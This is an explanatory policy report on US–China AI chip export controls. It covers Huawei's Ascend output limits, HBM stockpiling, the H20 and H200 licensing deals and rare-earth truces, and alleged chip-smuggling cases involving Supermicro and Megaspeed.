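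Losing access to servicing would hurt Chinese chipmakers soonest, because lithography machines drift out of adjustment and their parts wear out. Chinese plants have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market, so production would probably decline gradually rather than stop.

The bill is not law. Its supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called it too broad and said it might have to wait, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister planned to go to Washington to argue against it, because his government believes the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.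 ASML also argues that a ban would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, which is tested at the end of this section.

### TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory

Many of the AI chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 contained foreign parts. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that was not on the Entity List at the time. Engineers who took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B found a processor die that matched those TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. It says it complied with all the rules, and Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. As of July 2025, US officials were still investigating TSMC, which could face a fine of more than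 $1 billion.

Blablová and Rahman estimate that over 2 million dies reached Huawei through intermediaries, while Patel and colleagues estimate over 2.9 million. Each newer Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so the higher figure would be enough for 1.45 million chips.

BIS responded in January 2025 with its foundry due-diligence rule. Until then, a foundry could rely on what a customer told it about a chip unless it had reason to know better. Under the new rule, BIS presumes that any processor made with a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company packages the chip outside China and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Large AI processors have more than that (the H100 has 80 billion), and a packaging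 company can estimate the number from the size of the silicon without trusting the customer. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting network chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through other companies.

A month earlier, on 2 December 2024, BIS began requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which covered all HBM then in production. Press reports had predicted the rule for months, so buyers had plenty of time to prepare, and companies had until 31 December to comply. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks, out of the 11.4 million it sent in total. With other suppliers included, China built up about 13 million stacks. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so Samsung's shipments that month were enough for 875,000 chips,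 more than Huawei made in 2025.

### How many Ascends can China make?

The number of chips from a wafer depends heavily on their size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

yield = e<sup>−D × A</sup>

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates this with one of Huawei's phone processors, which measures 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70% of them work. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same figure to the dies of two Ascend chips on a 300-millimetre wafer.

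| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | about 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |

The smaller die gives about three and a half times as many chips per wafer, which is very likely why Huawei chose it when the company had to rely on SMIC. The tradeoff was lower speed. The 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. The older 910C has about three quarters of the H100's 16-bit speed.

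These yields are probably underestimates, since designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. Even at these yields, SMIC would have capacity to spare. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. At 25 chips per wafer, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take 5,000 wafers a month, or 8% of that capacity. The same number of 910Cs would take about 18,000, or 30%. SMIC also has to make phone processors, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* describes a rival AI chip designer that wants a share of the same lines. Even with these competing demands, the supply of processor dies is not the tightest limit on production.

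Huawei's production of AI chips is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for 250,000 chips. They calculated that SMIC could supply the dies for more than 5 million. Beijing's requests in trade talks are consistent with a memory shortage, since its negotiators asked for looser controls on HBM and not for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

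Huawei's total for 2026 is well above 250,000 because it has other sources of memory. Epoch AI breaks down its median estimate like this:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Korean HBM from the stockpile, eked out by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

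Huawei's 950PR chip reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which is mostly arithmetic, and reserves scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for generating answers.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei stockpiled 80% of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had built about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, production would have required 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000, or 430,000 in total. Epoch AI calls the smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unexplained jumps in two distributors'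 revenue. It expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blablová and Rahman | 400,000 (reported target) | – |
| IEEE ComSoc | about 300,000 (910C only) | about 600,000 (910C only) |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia, according to Epoch AI | 4.5 million | 5.9 million |

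Some of these figures measure different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays Bloomberg's reporting from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The 600,000 figure covers one model, and the same people expected up to 1.6 million dies across the whole range. Since an Ascend 910C contains two dies, that might mean only 800,000 chips.

The low forecast by Patel and colleagues assumes that Huawei would use only Chinese HBM. They left out slower memory because they considered it unsuitable for the leading models, but Huawei later designed half of its 2026 output around it. Their forecast of 250,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but it implies about twice as much memory, because the Ascend 910C in their forecast takes eight stacks and the 950DT in Epoch AI's takes four. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI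 uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. Huawei doesn't publish its chip output, and none of these numbers comes from audited accounts.

Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, and each is much less powerful. Epoch AI puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, 26 times as much. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking many of them together. One of its systems has 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably get a smaller share of their chips' theoretical speed than Nvidia's customers do.

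The HBM rule is now the main limit on Huawei's AI chips, but the lithography controls should matter more by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, or nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, CXMT's expansion should cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to about 9 times as it moves to finer processes that SMIC can't match without EUV. Nvidia would still have about 100 times as much computing power in total.

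In September 2026 Huawei said that it couldn't meet demand for its AI chips even within China. It also announced that the next one, the Ascend 960, would arrive in two versions, in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reports that the chip's supernode, a group of processors linked closely enough to work on one task, had shrunk from a planned 15,488 processors to 4,096, which experts attributed to limited capacity and memory.

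### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the export controls that ASML and others say are pushing it to do so. The state-backed lithography company SMEE dates from 2002, the "Made in China 2025" plan from 2015, and a 2017 national AI plan listed hardware as a weakness to overcome by 2030. This history doesn't show whether the controls have sped up China's progress.

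Purchases of chipmaking equipment suggest that the export controls helped Chinese toolmakers. Chinese suppliers provided about 10% of the equipment Chinese plants bought in 2022 and 35% in 2025, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware. The controls changed the plants' incentives more than the government's. A chipmaker that can buy the best foreign tool has little reason to risk its yield on a domestic one, and SMEE sold hardly any of its lithography machines for years, despite official support. Once foreign supply became unreliable, chipmakers had a reason to try Chinese tools, which gave the toolmakers customers and factory experience that subsidies had not. Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has also required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, so the controls don't explain all of the rise.

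The shift has also gone fastest where Chinese firms were already fairly close to their foreign competitors. They supply more than 40% of the tools for etching and thin films but only 18% of lithography tools, and those are mostly for older chips and packaging.

The best-known econometric study of the controls, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, measures their effect on American suppliers. It uses supply-chain records to compare American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with similar companies that had no such customers, before and after the controls. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover, and did not make up for the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly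 countries. Their shares lost $130 billion in value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell.

The American suppliers left a larger gap in the Chinese market than the law required, which matters for China's self-reliance. The study doesn't measure how well Chinese companies filled that gap.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) uses patents from both countries to measure how far each field of technology had split into American and Chinese branches. Where the split was wider, Chinese companies filed more patents but had lower productivity and lower market values. Wider splits also tended to be followed by greater Chinese dependence on American technology. A likely explanation is that companies spent effort reinventing what they could otherwise have bought. The results are correlations, and the data cover roughly the first two decades of the century,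 before the chip controls. Chinese companies also have incentives to file patents of little value, so a higher count is weak evidence of progress.

The controls have helped Huawei find customers for its AI chips but made it harder to supply them. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and few developers would have chosen Huawei's Ascend chips without them. But Patel and colleagues estimate that with unlimited memory Huawei could have made several times as many chips. Those chips would have contained Korean memory, so China would have had more computing power but been less self-reliant. American officials who want to limit Chinese AI in this decade can reasonably accept that the controls also lead to some extra Chinese toolmaking. The case for accepting this is weaker if they care more about the late 2030s, when AI Futures Project's dates suggest that China may no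 longer need ASML.

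## Bargaining over Nvidia's H20 and H200 and over rare earths

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China without a licence, although the chip was below every published limit. It allowed the sales again that summer in exchange for a share of the revenue, and in December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance. China had meanwhile restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that foreign factories need and can't easily buy elsewhere. Each government had begun offering to ease its controls if the other did the same. Few H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026, mostly because Beijing limited what its companies could import.

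### How chip controls entered the trade talks

The H20 requirement came in a letter to Nvidia rather than a published rule. It covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its connection speed or a combination of the two. These were the H20's strengths, and the 2023 limits had not restricted them. Nvidia had few other buyers for the H20 and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

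In July the administration promised to grant licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, tied the change to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which Chinese exporters had needed licences to ship since April. The following month Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. The payment was hard to reconcile with the security argument for the controls, since it would not reduce any help the chips could give the Chinese military. Nvidia sold very few H20s under the deal. Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

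On 30 September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. According to the later suspension notice in the Federal Register, the rule automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities. It counted their combined stakes, so it covered a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. Exporters therefore also had to find out who owned each buyer.

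Beijing responded on 9 October. It already required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and it now added five more. It also claimed authority over goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review applications connected with advanced chips case by case. The rules closely resembled Washington's foreign direct product rule and would have let Beijing hold up a sale of chipmaking equipment between two other countries. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

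He and President Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule, which had been in force for about six weeks. Under the terms of the BIS suspension, the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted. BIS estimated that the pause would spare exporters 245 licence applications. That is a small number for a rule that provoked such a reaction, but many sellers would presumably have dropped a doubtful customer rather than apply.

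China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. It had announced the ban in December 2024, one day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory. Exporters still needed licences for the first seven rare earths and still could not sell dual-use goods to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

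### Two more months

*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that when the year ran out, the two governments extended the truce by only two months, shortly before an expected meeting between the presidents.

| Suspended measure | First announced | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | January 2027 |
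| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | April 2025 | January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |

The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The Chinese dates come from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

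Even with the ban suspended, a company that wants to sell to one of the 16 entities must still apply to the Commerce Ministry, according to Xinhua. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the gallium extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". But a manufacturer that signs a supply contract today can't know whether the goods will be legal to ship in February, and that uncertainty gives Beijing some influence during the suspension.

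### Why the metals are hard to replace

Rare earths matter to AI processors because the machines that make them use these elements, though the processors themselves contain hardly any. Motors with neodymium magnets position the wafer inside a lithography machine, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep such magnets strong when they get hot. Yttrium oxide lines the chambers of etching tools so that the plasma doesn't erode the walls and drop particles on the wafer. Gallium goes into power electronics, lasers and radar chips, and germanium into the cores of the optical fibres that link servers.

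China refines roughly nine tenths of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its raw gallium and more than half of its germanium. Rare-earth ore is fairly common, and several countries mine it, but the elements in it are hard to separate. They are so alike chemically that a plant has to pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of tanks in a row, each of which enriches it only slightly. Such a plant takes years to build and tune, and processing the ore often leaves radioactive waste.

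Gallium and germanium raise a different problem because they are by-products. Refineries recover gallium while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and germanium comes mostly from zinc smelting and coal ash. The world uses only hundreds of tonnes of gallium a year, so nobody would build an alumina refinery to get it. A new supplier has to persuade an existing refinery to add the equipment, and investors know that cheap Chinese exports could return at any time and make it unprofitable. Chipmakers then have to test the new material for months, since traces of some impurities can spoil wafers.

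These controls also work quickly. Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of magnets, while a shortage of AI chips rarely stops a customer's business. But Beijing's advantage should shrink as it uses the controls. Buyers need small enough quantities to stockpile them or route them through third countries, and every scare makes it easier to finance a mine or refinery elsewhere. ASML's argument that export bans encourage the other side to build its own industry applies to China's metals as well as to American chips.

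### The January 2026 rule for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the president's decision on the H200 into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. A sale still needs a licence, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth figure is the total for all of a chip's memory, both the stacks beside the processor and any ordinary memory chips on the board.

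| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Can it get case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 36,000 with 8-bit numbers, 56,000 with 4-bit | 8,000 | No |

AMD's chip is so close to the first ceiling that officials probably set that ceiling to include it. The rule names the AMD chip and the H200 as examples.

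The lighter review covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still face a presumption of denial, as do direct shipments from Taiwan to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that Nvidia has to bring the H200 into the United States first because TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and that the government charges a 25% tariff when the chips arrive. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is probably easier to defend legally than the government's 15% share of H20 revenue.

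An independent laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment while the chips are in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the deal. It chooses the sample itself and checks that processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the exporter declared. Testing would catch a seller who shipped a faster chip under the H200's name, but it can't show where a chip goes after it reaches China.

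The volume limit applies to each chip model separately, with no limit on the total across models. The total TPP of a model's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP of that model shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from its first commercial shipment to the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so in practice Nvidia can sell one in China for every two it has sold in the United States. The count includes past years, so the cap is generous at the start, but it grows only as long as American customers keep buying the H200, a chip from 2024.

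The applicant must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order for advanced chips or take foundry capacity away from American customers. *Emerging Technology*, a policy series from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, doubts that anyone could truthfully certify this in 2026. TSMC and the memory makers had more orders than they could fill, and some customers were offering twice the normal price. Capacity used for Chinese orders would otherwise almost certainly have gone into chips for companies in the United States. The certification can protect American customers only if BIS checks the wafers, memory and packaging that went into the H200s, as well as Nvidia's stock of finished chips.

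Much of the rest concerns checks on remote users. The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must give BIS a list of any customers that will use the chips remotely from China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or that have a parent company in one of them. Military users are not allowed access. A cloud company needs BIS's agreement to pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application.

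BIS depends on the Chinese buyer for most of this information. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The chips may not have come from a licensed shipment, since resellers also handle smuggled ones. But a customer who can buy on the grey market doesn't need to pass the licence checks.

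### How many H200s arrived

BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark all of them "Approved, not shipped". For the volume cap to allow all of them, American customers must have received nearly 1.8 million chips of the same models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

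By then the main obstacle was in Beijing. Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should run the models on Chinese processors, and they were prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those have to stay outside the mainland. In practice that means Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

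Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). By then, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At 700 watts each, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of that size. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A year earlier, an eight-chip server cost roughly 2 million yuan in China, or about $35,000 per chip. If Nvidia received $30,000 for each H200, it sold 80,000 of them, whereas 600,000 would have brought in $18 billion. Nvidia may have booked some of the chips as sales to other places or not yet booked them, or the two people may have been wrong.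 The revenue is consistent with the reports of 10,000 chips for each of several companies.

In a forecast from early 2026, legally imported H200s made up about 60% of the AI computing power China would acquire that year, Huawei chips about 25%, and smuggled chips most of the rest. The central estimate for the total was the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Converted by 8-bit speed, the H200 share would be about 440,000 chips, so sales of 80,000 are less than a fifth of the forecast amount.

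The forecast was also far too low on Huawei. It gave Huawei a quarter of the total, or about 180,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI now estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so 80,000 of them would be about 8% of the combined total from Nvidia and Huawei. If 600,000 crossed from Hong Kong before the end of the year, their share would be about 40%.

On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said only that national security was bringing "major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia can easily afford the loss, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre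 revenue it reported for the quarter.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia's case for selling to China rests largely on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it hard to switch to Huawei's chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that continued sales would preserve American leadership and keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. When a company buys Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's, Huawei loses revenue and the daily use that would expose faults in its software. As long as Chinese developers have no good alternative, Washington can threaten to cut them off.

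The argument holds only if Huawei loses sales to Nvidia, and at present it loses few. Huawei doesn't have enough memory to make all the chips that China alone would buy, so an H200 that reaches a Chinese data centre mostly adds to the country's computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip. This could change by 2028 if CXMT makes much more high-bandwidth memory. Huawei might then have chips to spare, and would lose customers to Nvidia.

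A second weakness is that Beijing can follow the same reasoning. Chinese commentators worry that the H200 would make the country's AI dependent on a supply that Washington can cut at will, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate. They have good reason to worry, because within five months of 2025 Washington blocked the H20, promised to release it and took a share of the revenue. Telling companies to train models on Nvidia chips and run them on Chinese ones is a sensible response, since it gives China some of the benefit of Nvidia's chips and guarantees Huawei a market.

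Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products badly. The price of an H200 server in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. This demand supports Huang's argument that the attachment to Nvidia is strong. But the orders also weaken the case for selling the H200 to China, because the RTX cards run the same software and so keep developers on CUDA without giving them Nvidia's stronger chips.

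### Selling the input China lacks most

Opponents of the sales first point to China's chip shortage. Researchers at DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the Institute for Progress says Huawei doesn't plan to match it until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. The H200 also comes with high-bandwidth memory, the component that Huawei lacks most and can't legally buy separately.

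Finished chips would help China far more than extra memory would. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its processors would be much slower.

The Institute for Progress estimated the effect of unrestricted sales by comparing the AI computing power that each country would gain from chips made in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unrestricted H200 exports, it would gain only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The lowest figure is for a scenario with very large Chinese orders and little use of 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 doesn't support and at which the newest American chips are much faster.

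These numbers are for a policy that nobody adopted. The January rule capped sales, and Beijing then held them far below the cap. Eighty thousand H200s are about 0.3% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. The stockpile in Hong Kong would matter more if it really holds 600,000 chips, because it would then have about two thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make this year.

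Supporters reply that the H200 is an old chip. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, expected Washington to keep Chinese buyers one or two generations behind as the rest of the world moved to Nvidia's B300 and then to Rubin. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). But developers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, which makes the delay less of a barrier. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build supercomputers about as powerful as the top American ones at roughly 50% higher cost. Rich companies with state support could pay that, so the effect of the sales depends much more on the number of chips than on their age.

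### Congress and the licences

Several bills would take some of these decisions away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. The January rule's certification about American supply has the same aim, but BIS can change its own rule at any time.

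The SAFE Chips Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for 30 months for chips above the existing limits, including the H200. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Representative Brian Mast, would treat chips more like weapons by giving Congress 30 days to examine a proposed sale and the power to stop it with a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. A president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale would normally need two thirds of both houses. Even so, the administration would have to tell Congress about each licence before the chips left.

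Legislators have since turned their attention to how BIS handled the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. According to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*, Lutnick is due to testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, after senators raised the possibility of a subpoena. The affiliates rule will come back into force less than four weeks later unless the two governments extend the truce again.

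## Megaspeed, Supermicro and the smuggling of chips

Smuggling has probably brought far more Nvidia computing power into China than licensed H200 sales have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold about 80,000 H200s in China in the quarter to October 2026. In the largest known cases, a company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought servers in its own name and sent them on to China.

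The trade is profitable because controlled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker reportedly received $103 million for servers that had cost about $50 million. Sellers can advertise openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling goods that American law controls.

### The route from the assembler to China

The largest smuggling case in the American courts concerns Supermicro, one of the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route without naming the manufacturer:

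1. Liaw and Chang work with brokers who have customers in China.
2. They get executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use.
3. The defendants and Company-1 give the manufacturer false records, so that its staff approve the order with Company-1 as the end user.
4. The manufacturer assembles the servers, often in the United States, ships them to its site in Taiwan and delivers them to Company-1.
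5. A logistics company repacks them in unmarked boxes and sends them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held around 80,000 chips, which would be about 10,000 servers with eight chips each. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they specify is $510 million worth from late April to mid-May 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes a text Liaw sent earlier in 2025 that urged an executive to "run fast before May 13". He probably meant before the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect that week.

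Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant. It put Liaw and Chang on leave, according to Converge Digest, and told Fox News that the alleged conduct violates its policies.

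### Where the checks failed

Chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia generally needed no licence until November 2026, so BIS had usually not examined the buyer before the servers shipped. The first real check was by Supermicro's own compliance staff, who relied on documents that one of the company's founders was allegedly helping to falsify.

For a Supermicro audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummies, non-working copies of the servers, to hide that the real ones had already gone to China. They made thousands of dummies and reused some for a Commerce Department check that *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies.

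An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers can't tell a good dummy from a server. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed the dummies, but the participants knew about the inspection in advance and had time to prepare. Another order, for 2,400 H100s, was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but the servers reportedly still went to a Chinese appliance maker.

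BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 well before the charges became public, but by then most of the alleged diversion had taken place.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company, founded in 2023, with servers in Malaysian data centres. A cloud company can be better cover for smuggling than a shell company because it has a genuine use for large orders of chips. Such a company can install some of the chips, show them to visitors and send the rest elsewhere, so inspectors have to account for every server.

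The best-known evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China comes from Bloomberg, which reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China, or they might have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not visited.

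Official statements confirm an investigation but give no number of diverted chips. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

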